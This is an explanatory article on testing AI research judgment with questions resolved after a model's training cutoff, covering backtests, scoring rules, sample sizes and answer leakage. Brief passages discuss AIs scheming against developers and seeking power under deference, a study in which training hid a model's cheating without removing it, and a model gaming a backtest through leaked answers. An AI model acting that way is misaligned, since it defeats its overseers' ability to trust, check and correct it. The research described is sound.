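# Testing AI research judgment on questions resolved after its training cutoff

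## What is being tested, and why anyone would test it

Research judgment, or research taste, is the ability to choose good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions when no rule gives the answer. To test an AI system's judgment, researchers ask it about experiments, research directions or world events whose outcomes became known only after its training data ended, so it cannot do well by remembering the answers. Much of the interest in these tests comes from people who expect AI systems to take over large parts of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and want to know in advance how far to trust them.

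Suppose that in December 2025 the head of a research group has one team to assign for the next few years and asks an AI system where to put it. Both options are in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The more ambitious option is to try to understand networks completely, by finding their working parts and tracing how those parts produce behaviour. Leo Gao defended that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, partly on the ground that such understanding makes it much easier to work out what is actually going on. The more modest option is to give up on completeness and use whatever partial understanding helps with a specific safety problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had switched to this approach. The AI system recommends the modest option.

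The head of the group had to decide without knowing whether the AI's advice was good, and would still not have known a year later. The DeepMind team's own history suggests that finding out takes a long time. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of them active at a time, in the hope that each component means something to a person. Looking back, the team thought it had made significant tactical errors, and that six months of early work on this one method had taught it little about whether the method would work. A year after the DeepMind announcement, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-term goal of full understanding, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This seems to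 support the AI's advice, but only weakly. Lindsey's reasons have much to do with present needs, such as monitoring current models and investigating their misbehaviour, and a laboratory can change its priorities without anyone having shown that the old goal was out of reach. The DeepMind team itself could not rule out that more ambitious goals would work with time and investment.

### Research judgment and its parts

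In *Research Taste Exercises*, Chris Olah (2021) used "taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste in language models, extends the term to any open-ended project decision with no obvious way to find the right answer, and divides these decisions into strategic and tactical ones. Strategic taste includes choosing problems and recognizing when an odd result is worth pursuing. Tactical taste includes designing experiments that distinguish between rival hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results.

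The sparse autoencoder story involves all of these kinds of judgment. Choosing to work on the method for much of a year was a strategic decision. The team then measured its progress by how closely an autoencoder could reproduce a network's activity using few components, instead of trying the tool on practical tasks, a design it came to regret. The results were also hard to interpret, because the error went down but nobody could say what a smaller error meant or how small it had to get. A researcher might be good at one of these things and poor at another. *TastyBench* leaves open how closely tactical taste is related to strategic taste, so a test of one may reveal little about the other.

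Research judgment is a different skill from coding. A model with excellent engineering could have built every autoencoder flawlessly and still spent the year improving the wrong metric. *TastyBench* points out that many benchmarks examine the engineering side of AI research and few examine the rest, although a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same hardware. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge research proposals, partly because a poor initial direction can waste so much time. They gave models pairs of AI safety proposals and counted how often each model preferred the one that experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models, scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of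 agentic work. With 92 pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points in either direction, so the ranking of models means little, but the results still suggest that a model can be strong at general agentic work and weak at judging proposals.

Factual knowledge also differs from judgment, and is harder to separate from it. A model may have read every paper on sparse autoencoders and be able to recount their findings. Its judgment shows in what it predicts for experiments whose results it has not read.

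### Questions the model has not read the answer to

An examiner can test a model's research judgment by asking about results found after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data should contain nothing. The examiner knows these results, but the model should not have seen them in training. With an experiment published before the cutoff, a right answer may be only memory, and with one that nobody has run, the examiner has no result to mark the answer against.

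The DeepMind team had predicted that a classifier built from sparse autoencoder components, being easier to interpret, would also hold up better on data unlike its training data. This turned out to be mostly false. An examiner could describe the experiment to a model whose training data stop before that result and ask how likely the prediction is to come true. This would make a good question because the model would have to reason its way to an answer that specialists had got wrong.

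A single question like this proves almost nothing, since a coin flip would get it right half the time. Over a few hundred questions, luck averages out, and the system's scored predictions on resolved questions form something like a track record. Examiners can run a backtest, using questions that have already resolved, or a prospective test, in which they record the predictions before anyone knows the outcome.

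The same idea works for any subject where new answers keep appearing. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith suggests testing models on recent results in string theory and on world events from after the cutoff. If a model's cutoff is too recent to be useful, developers could train a separate model only on data from before an earlier date, though he notes that this costs far more.

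### Deference, and why developers may be pushed into it

Deference means acting on an AI's judgment without being able to check it independently, as a group head might when following its advice on interpretability. It comes in degrees. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked through the extreme case in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). Under full deference, AIs do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their more capable successors, manage outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. People no longer have control in the sense that matters to Greenblatt, because no safeguard would reliably contain the AIs if they turned out to be seeking power for their own ends.

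Deference can also be partial. People might keep a weak form of control and continue to do the work themselves in some fields, while trusting AIs in others that are hard to check. Developers can also defer task by task, relying on AIs completely for some tasks and keeping their checks on the rest. Greenblatt expects this to become important well before full deference does, and the interpretability recommendation is a small example of it.

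He thinks that deferring to AI in a rush poses huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better. But he worries that developers may not be able to refuse. As AI systems improve, keeping decisions in human hands becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible", and beyond some level of capability, the methods for containing an untrusted AI also fail.

Greenblatt imagines AIs that work at perhaps fifty times human speed, which means an AI would do about four years of human work in a month. If reviewing that work takes a person even a quarter as long as doing it would, one month's output takes a year to review. Greenblatt expects review to be about this slow in some fields, where checking a multi-year project would take the relevant experts at least many months and possibly years.

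The decision to defer therefore depends on how deferring compares with the alternatives in the time that remains. Greenblatt allows that if time is short enough, deferring could make sense as a last resort even if the AIs are probably scheming, which means hiding their own aims and working against their developers. For most of the post, though, he assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately, and asks what else could go wrong. One of his main concerns is research judgment. The AIs would have to reason well in fields with poor or no feedback, and poor taste in conceptual alignment research could leave them too slow at the work that keeps later systems safe. One of the tests he proposes is forecasting with held-out data.

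Carlsmith is less willing to assume that automating alignment research means deferring to the AIs that do it. AIs could do the research at the level of the best human experts while people evaluate the results as they arrive and intervene only when they find a problem. This would relieve much of the time pressure. But it requires people to tell good work from bad, which they can do far better for some kinds of research than for others.

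### Checkable and uncheckable questions

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Sometimes they can just check whether a number went up, as when a new training method scores better on a fixed measure. What he calls normal science requires fuzzier judgments, such as whether an experiment was good or a hypothesis fits the data, but people can check these against experiments and mathematical proof, and experts have a good record of coming to agree. Conceptual research lacks these checks. People think and argue until they reach a view, and no later result shows who was right. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where disagreement tends to last.

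For Carlsmith, whether research counts as conceptual depends on how others can check it, not on how clever it is. He does not count Einstein's relativity, although it was an enormous conceptual advance, because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. It also matters when the check becomes possible. A forecast about the 2040s has a true answer, but that doesn't help someone who must decide today whether to believe it.

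Individual questions are similarly either checkable or uncheckable. A question is checkable if people can settle it reliably before they must act on the answer.

Alignment research has many questions that experiments can answer. Betley and colleagues tested whether further training on insecure code makes a language model misaligned, and found that it does. Baker and colleagues tested whether penalising a model for writing bad intentions into its reasoning stops it from cheating on its tasks. They found that the training hid the cheating without removing it. Carlsmith cites both studies as examples of empirical alignment research, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat the experiments.

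For some questions, data are relevant, but no experiment that people could finish before deciding would settle the answer. One is whether a safety case is sound for an AI system more capable than any that exists. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a catastrophe. The most direct experiment would be to build the system and run it, but the safety case has to justify doing that beforehand. Another such question is which overall strategy gives the best chance of managing the risks from AI, which Greenblatt returns to several times.

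A question can become checkable over time. Researchers could once only theorise about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training while holding other goals. Carlsmith notes that parts of that discussion became testable as models grew more capable. A question may also be checkable only in part. Researchers can test whether a sparse classifier performs better on unfamiliar data, and the result should influence the choice between the two interpretability programmes, but it isn't enough to decide between them.

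AIs may be good at questions whose answers can't be checked. Carlsmith thinks it unclear whether conceptual research will be much harder to automate than experimental work, and in 2025 he already found frontier models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. The difficulty is that people who have to rely on an AI's answers, about safety cases for example, could struggle to tell from its arguments whether its judgment is excellent or only sounds that way.

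People in that position can still look at where the work came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook, which can be evaluated by following the physics or by asking about the professors' reputation and the peer review. A track record is also evidence about the source. But it can contain only questions with known answers, and the pressure to defer is greatest where the answers will not come in time. The central question is whether a good record on checkable questions can justify relying on an AI's judgment about uncheckable ones. Any argument that it can needs premises about what the record measures and how far the underlying skill extends. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of the benchmark's creators said it was uncertain how well taste in verifiable research will generalise to research that is hard to verify.

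## Backtests and prospective tests: how they are run and scored

A backtest gives results quickly because the examiner already knows the outcomes. The hard part is recreating what was public before anyone knew those outcomes. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) recreated this information for 287 yes-or-no questions on nine subjects, from finance to weather.

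### Running a backtest

They first chose a forecast date, July 1, 2026, and had every model answer as if it were that day. The date has to come after the training cutoff of every model in the test, which is easy to get wrong when the cutoffs differ. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) used a single boundary for six models. It counted questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onwards as post-cutoff and left out the preceding six months as a buffer. But one of the six, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has a stated cutoff of January 2026, so a question that resolved in autumn 2025 was not post-cutoff for that model.

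Each question must be one that somebody could have asked on the forecast date. For scheduled events such as company earnings, Wang and colleagues had an AI agent pick releases from calendars published before July 1, and a template turned each release into a question. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier figures, so nobody can choose it with the outcome in mind. For one-off events such as elections and drug approvals, the agent searched older news. The researchers also took questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on whether an event will happen, so the price works as a probability. A second agent checked that each agent-written question was unambiguous and still open on the forecast date. The agents wrote some questions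 with the outcomes visible, so the procedure was not perfectly blind.

Tests differ in what they let the model look up. Li and colleagues gave each model only the question. Wang and colleagues let models search the live web, old versions of Wikipedia articles, and an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before July 1. Because a web page can change after its stated date, a separate model first read each page, without seeing the question or its answer, and withheld any that contained later information or whose timing remained unclear. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four safeguards: a date filter on the search engine, a classifier that looks for later content, date limits on other data tools, and a block on the sites that publish the answers. Some later information may still get through, which is one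 form of temporal leakage.

The model then states a probability, and the examiner compares it with the outcome reported by a source named in advance. Wang and colleagues dropped questions whose outcome they could not establish. They scored each model only on the questions it answered, and two models declined to answer some political questions. Scoring this way is reasonable when refusals are rare, but it would favor a model that often skipped hard questions.

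An examiner can also replay the same event at several dates. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,568 Polymarket events. An event with n usable days gets about √n forecast dates, limited to between three and ten, and the news archive grows from one date to the next. Examiners can then see whether a model's forecasts improve as evidence arrives.

Backtests of research judgment follow the same steps with different material. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models a research goal and two competing ideas, such as two methods for bypassing a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, and at least one idea in each test pair appeared after June 1, 2024, the cutoff of their main model. The model could look up only papers from before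 that date. They counted the idea that did better on more benchmarks as the winner and excluded ties. They paired ideas only within a single paper, because two papers may test their methods under different conditions. Software extracted the data from the papers, and people checked it, finding 11% of sampled labels wrong in the first round of cross-checking and 2.5% in the last. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) draws its pairs from public benchmark leaderboards instead.

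### Recording predictions before the outcome

A prospective test needs a strict timetable, though the examiner doesn't have to recreate the past. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a long-running example, is built around a bank of open questions. Every night, software adds questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others generated from data series such as share prices or protest counts. Every two weeks the organisers draw a set of questions (1,000 at launch). They draw it ten days before forecasts are due, to leave time to survey people, but give it to AI teams only 24 hours before the deadline, so that nobody can work through the questions by hand.

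Each data-series question calls for forecasts at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years. Forecasts are final after the deadline, and software checks every night which questions have resolved. Until a market question resolves, the organisers score it against the latest crowd forecast. If a model leaves a question blank, they fill in the crowd's forecast for a market question and 50% for a data question. The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a shorter window in its tournaments for AI systems. Each question stays open for 24 hours, and only the last forecast counts.

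### Speed, cleanliness and time span

An examiner can backtest a new model the day it comes out. A prospective test takes weeks or years, and developers may replace the model before the test ends. Models that enter in different rounds also face different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* introduced a difficulty-adjusted score to compare such models on ForecastBench. The score penalises errors less on hard questions and gives less credit for success on easy ones, so the comparison depends on how well the institute has estimated the difficulty.

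In a prospective test, the outcome cannot leak because it does not exist yet, although a model may still copy human forecasts it finds online. For research questions, unpublished results offer much of the same protection without the wait. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 35 ideas for which other researchers had run experiments but never released the results.

A backtest can cover only the time between the cutoff and the present. Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, so their questions extend at most about three months ahead. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues found that this window is narrowing as developers train on more recent data and release new models sooner. They also warn that success over short horizons may not carry over to longer ones. The window is too short to test a choice between research programmes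 that takes years to prove right or wrong. A prospective test can do so if the examiner is willing to wait, but ForecastBench's first ten-year answers will not arrive until 2034.

Training separate models on older data, as Carlsmith suggests, would lengthen the window, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) includes three families of such models. But anyone who wants to rely on a newer model has to argue that the older models' record applies to it. Another idea, which requires no new training, is to tell a current model to ignore everything it learned after some date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this on 470 resolved questions and found that it did not work.

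### Turning answers into scores

When a model chooses between two options, the natural score is pairwise accuracy:

accuracy = (pairs in which the model picked the winner) / (all pairs)

Guessing at random between two ideas would normally score 50%, but the scoring rule can change this. Language models sometimes change their answer when the two ideas swap places, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and marked inconsistent answers wrong. Under that rule, a model that guessed at random each time would score 25% on average, and one that always chose whichever idea came first would score zero.

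Accuracy also ignores confidence. A model that gives an experiment a 55% chance of success and one that gives it 95% count as equally right if it succeeds. The usual score for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability that event i happens, and yᵢ is 1 if it happens and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to each of a set of events and is calibrated, so 80% of them happen. Its expected score is 0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.16. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

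If the true probability is q, the expected score for saying p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the forecast and the second is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster does best by stating its real belief. Scores with this property are called strictly proper. Some sensible-looking scores lack it. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the example of a score equal to the probability placed on what happened. Under that score, a forecaster who believes 80% would expect 0.68 for saying 80% and 0.80 for saying 100%.

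They also propose the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which is easier to read. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50, one with perfect foresight scores 100, and the calibrated 80% forecaster scores 60. They say the index is also strictly proper, but on a single question it reduces to absolute error, which rewards exaggeration as described above. This problem should shrink as the number of questions grows.

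The log score treats confident mistakes more harshly:

log score = (1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

A higher log score is better, and zero is perfect. If a model goes from 99% to 99.9% on an event that then fails to happen, its Brier score barely changes, but its log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. At 100% the penalty is infinite, which is why Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% (*Scores FAQ*). Errors in the answer key also matter more under the log score than under the Brier score. In a simple model by Paleka and colleagues, where a share η of outcomes is wrongly recorded, forecasters do best to keep their probabilities at least 2η/(1 + 2η) away from 0 and 1. If 2.5% of outcomes are wrong, they do best to stay between about 5% and 95%, even when they are surer than that.

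Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. To measure it, examiners commonly sort forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and compute the expected calibration error:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/N) × |average forecast in bin b − share of events in bin b that happened|

where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b. Discrimination is the ability to rank likelier outcomes higher. One common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half.

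Different scores can rank the same forecasters differently. For example, three forecasters might answer the same 200 questions, half of which resolve yes. Two of them sort the questions into the same two groups of 100, one with 80 yes outcomes and the other with 20, but assign different probabilities to the groups. The third gives every question a 50% probability.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
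|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 80% and 20% | 0.16 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Says 99% and 1% | 0.20 | −0.93 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.50 |

The overconfident forecaster beats the uninformative one on the Brier score but loses to it on the log score. Calibration alone can't distinguish the best forecaster from one who knows nothing. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal election among 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to everyone else is less well calibrated but much more useful. The second forecast's Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

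Li and colleagues use a standard decomposition of the Brier score that shows how these qualities combine. The score equals a term for miscalibration, minus a term for how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, plus a term for how evenly the outcomes are split. For the first forecaster in the table, this is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16.

### How much evidence a record holds

Suppose a model's true accuracy on two-way questions is 60%, and an examiner wants to show that it beats a coin. A conventional test accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference, in either direction, where there is none, and aims for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent questions it needs is

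N = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

For a true accuracy of 55%, the number of questions needed rises to about 780. Distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from one with 50% takes nearly 390 questions per model if the two answer different questions. Examiners can usually use fewer by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one, as Li and colleagues did.

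Many real tests are smaller than this. On the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would pass the test above only about half the time. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a live comparison between an AI system and market prices on 64 markets. The system's developers considered that too few to tell the two apart.

The top score in a ranking is much weaker evidence of skill than the same score from a model chosen beforehand, because the best of many scores is likely to have benefited from luck. On 92 questions, a model that guesses has an expected score of 50% with a standard deviation of about 5.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 20 guessing models should score about 50 + 1.87 × 5.2, or roughly 60%, which is what Claude Fable 5 scored as the best model on *TASTE*.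 This doesn't prove that it was guessing. Real models also tend to give similar answers, so luck would raise the best score among them less than it would among 20 independent guessers.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) applied this reasoning to 527 entries on ForecastBench, testing whether each beat the market price. Most were clearly worse than the price. Among the 90 that might have matched it, chance alone would make about two look significantly better, and two did. An examiner can guard against such flukes by retesting the winner on new questions, or by choosing the method of comparison before the results are in, as Metaculus recommends.

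### Linked questions and bold guesses

All these sums assume the questions are independent. Metaculus once asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a certain strain of mpox by the end of 2024. The more widely the virus spread, the more answers would be yes, so a forecaster who was right about the spread would be right about most of the countries. The 15 answers therefore provide much less evidence of skill than answers to 15 unrelated questions would.

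A textbook approximation shows how much can disappear. If questions come in groups of k, and a model's scores within a group have correlation ρ, then N questions are worth about

N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to 54. A test that seemed big enough to detect 60% accuracy is then far too small. Research questions have the same problem when several pairs come from one paper and share an idea.

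Metaculus gives logically related questions less weight. Each question in a group of N has a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so three related questions together count as 1.5 and 64 count as about six. Metaculus says that reasonable people may disagree about the weights. In one unfinished tournament, the weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th place and another from 18th to 36th, which suggests that the original ranking was noisy.

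When many questions depend on the same event, a model can also score well by guessing how that event will turn out. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics in 2025. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners of the coming presidential election. A model that assumed one winner would score very badly if it was wrong, but if it was right it would look highly skilled across many questions.

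In their example, a hidden fair coin decides whether a long series of flips will come up heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. One forecaster always gives heads a 67% chance, another always gives 33%, and a third, who is honest about not knowing, always gives 50%. The bold forecaster who turns out to be right has an expected log score of −0.64 per flip and the other bold one −0.87, while the honest forecaster gets −0.69 either way. Over many such contests the honest forecaster has the best average, since the bold ones average about −0.75, but in any single long contest it almost always comes second.

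People do this deliberately. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted trying to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". Paleka and colleagues doubt that language models are consistent enough to follow such a strategy, but if many models with different biases enter, the one whose bias happens to fit the period will tend to come first even without one. They suggest repeating the test over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that one election can't determine the results of every period. A backtest with only one forecast date lacks this protection, however many questions it contains.

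### What to compare a score with

A Brier score means little without knowing what an uninformed forecaster would have scored on the same questions. If only 5% of the events in a set happen, always predicting 5% scores 0.0475, far better than the 0.16 of the skilled forecaster in the table. Li and colleagues therefore compared each model with a forecast that always predicted the base rate, the overall share of questions that resolved yes. On their later questions, this constant forecast scored 0.216, and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The comparison slightly disadvantages the models, because nobody could have known the exact base rate in advance.

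Simple rules can be harder to beat than uninformed guessing. On ForecastBench, entrants see the market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculates that copying this price would score about 71 on the Brier Index, so a model that scores 68 is well above the 50 of an uninformed forecast but does worse than copying the price. For pairs of research ideas, obvious rules are to pick the newer or the longer one. Wen and colleagues checked whether their system relied on either rule by comparing its accuracy on pairs where the rule gives the right answer with its accuracy on pairs where the rule fails.

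Human experts are the most informative baseline if they have the same information as the models and enough time. Metaculus has professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots and, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, hides their forecasts from the bots. ForecastBench originally had people and models answer the same questions by the same date, but it now compares new models with human forecasts from mid-2024. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objects that the two sides now answer different questions, and that the people worked alone, with many questions and little time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the comparison, but its first objection accurately describes the design, and the difficulty adjustment can only partly correct for the difference in questions.

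Experts may need even more time to judge research. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, and compared their majority votes with the system's answers on 45 pairs. Each researcher spent about nine minutes on a pair. That is enough for a considered first impression, but a group planning its next six months of work would first read the related papers and argue about them. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points for both the researchers' accuracy and the system's.

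## How answers leak into a test of prediction

A backtest measures judgment only if the answers are unknown to the model, meaning that they had no influence on anything it learned from or was shown. The model may know the causes of an outcome, since forecasters work from causes, but it must not have seen anything that resulted from the outcome, such as a news report, a citation or a remark by someone who had seen the data.

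A backtest with a fixed forecast date has to exclude all information from after that date, not just the outcome. A model forecasting an election a year ahead should not have polls from the final week, even though they don't contain the result. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) distinguishes answer leakage, where a model has memorised the outcome, from evidence leakage, where it has absorbed later information that correlates with the outcome.

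Each result should be dated by when it was first shared outside the laboratory, whether in a preprint, a talk or a code repository. Suppose a team posts a preprint in March, a model's training data end in June, and a journal publishes the paper in October. The result looks new to the model if dated by the journal, but the model could have trained on the preprint. Results in the same paper can need different dates. If a reviewer asked for another experiment and the team ran it in August, the outcome of that experiment is still a fair question.

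Rumours can also leak answers, and they are harder to date. If people at a conference in May posted that an experiment had worked, their posts were based on the actual result, and a model trained on them has part of the answer. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) dates each claim from when it became public or could be derived from public information, so a model may work out a result that earlier papers only imply. But if any specialist could have done the same, the question is a weak test of judgment.

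Developers also train models after pretraining, the main phase of training on a large body of text. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while training on people's preferences between answers adds a little information about events after that date. The real cutoff is the date of the newest material used in any stage of training.

Knowing part of an answer helps more than one might expect. In a simple model by Zhang and Stadie, leakage pulls a forecast a fraction w of the way from its honest value to the outcome. The Brier score squares the remaining distance, so the error falls by

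error removed = (honest error) × w(2 − w)

If an event happens, a 60% forecast made without leaked information has a squared error of 0.16. A rumour that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 80%, cuts that error by three quarters, to 0.04. Leakage distorts scores most on questions where the error would otherwise be large, which are the questions that would have revealed the most about judgment.

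### Questions that give away their own answers

A backtest can leak answers when it includes questions because they have already resolved. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. If the answer is already known in 2035, it must be yes, because nobody could be sure of a no until 2040. Similarly, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a test in 2025 includes the question as resolved, a model can infer from the date that the answer is no.

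They looked for such questions in published datasets. In a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, whose questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, at least 3.8% had resolved early in this way. In another, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. If a model answers a tenth of the questions perfectly because of the leak and averages 0.20 on the other questions, its overall score improves to 0.18. Nobody has shown that a model exploited this, and to do so it would have to infer that it was in a backtest.

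Questions written after the event often give away their answers, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged over 90% of the dataset to be too specific in this way, and found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions right. Questions based on research papers are biased too, because people seldom write a paper about a new method that did worse than the old one.

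The remedy for early resolution is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test. This discards many long-range questions, which were already scarce.

### Search engines with hindsight

Many backtests rely on a search engine's date filter to hide anything newer than the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they collected about 100 pages from Google, with the date limit set to the day the question opened. A language model then graded each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (gives the answer). For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

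El Lahib and colleagues then measured how leaks affected forecasts, using 93 questions from after the cutoff of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. The model's Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than always saying 50%, and 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly. It did about as well with no pages (0.244) as with clean ones, so on these questions the whole benefit of searching came from leakage. But they had picked questions for which some page gave away the answer, so the effect on a full backtest would be smaller. They also used the same model to grade the pages for leakage and to make the forecasts. Its grades matched people's on 76% of a sample.

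Some pages had changed since they were first published. A missile database first published in 2017 included launches through 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information itself, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch from December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but discussed Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal an answer. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and lists no war by 2024, the reader learns that there wasn't one. Leaks are more common for older forecast dates because pages have had longer to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for 2021 questions contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025 questions.

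Even with the leaky pages removed, search results can still leak answers, because today's search engines rank old pages using today's knowledge. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only results from before 2020, pages about American politics ranked highly, although the date had no strong link with politics until 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

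Removing pages can also make the model look better at prediction than it is. Suppose an article pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it. The filter drops the article because of the correction, so the model is never shown the misleading evidence that a forecaster would have read at the time.

### Loose cutoffs and borrowed forecasts

A model without search can still have information about events after its stated cutoff. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15, which officials had announced only on November 8. This suggests that the model had information from after October, but it could have guessed the day,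 since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. A developer's standing instructions can also reveal later events. The instructions for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Examiners can try to infer a model's true cutoff from its behaviour, but the methods are imprecise. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a method that finds the year at which a model switches from past to future tense. Across 13 models, two versions missed the true cutoff by an average of 0.85 and 0.75 years. An older method, based on how well a model predicts text from different dates, missed by 2.71 years. These errors are too large to confirm that a question resolved two months after the stated cutoff also resolved after the true one.

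Models can also copy human forecasts. In May 2023, people on the prediction market Manifold began betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model trained on those pages could repeat the crowd's view. Forecasts made before an outcome do not depend on it, so copying them isn't leakage in the strict sense, but it undermines any claim that the model independently matched human forecasters. Paleka and colleagues suggest scoring models on how much they improve on the crowd, in which case the examiner can show them the market price.

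### Separating leakage from fresher knowledge

A common check for leakage is to compare a model's error on questions from before and after its cutoff. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* used this check on models told to rely only on information from before January 2023. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between older and newer questions overall, with 91% closed for business questions and 33% for politics.

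The newer questions might have been harder, so the paper also compares two models on the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran to about the end of the year, had a better score of 0.136. DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that neither could have seen, so greater general ability does not explain its lead on the 2024 questions.

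This controls for difficulty, but DeepSeek also had more recent training data. A model trained on news up to November should forecast December's events better than one whose training data ends in September, even if neither was trained on news from December.

Zhang and Stadie show that an examiner can easily mistake this recency effect for leakage. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, then compared the earlier questions with the later ones. Four of the five failed the usual check because their scores relative to the crowd were better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points, even though none of the models should have seen the answers.

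They also prove that more data of this kind cannot solve the problem. The error measured before the cutoff is the error the model would have made without leakage, minus the amount by which leakage reduced it. A skilled model with no leakage can therefore have the same record as a mediocre model with a lot of it. To tell them apart, the examiner needs a point of comparison from outside the backtest.

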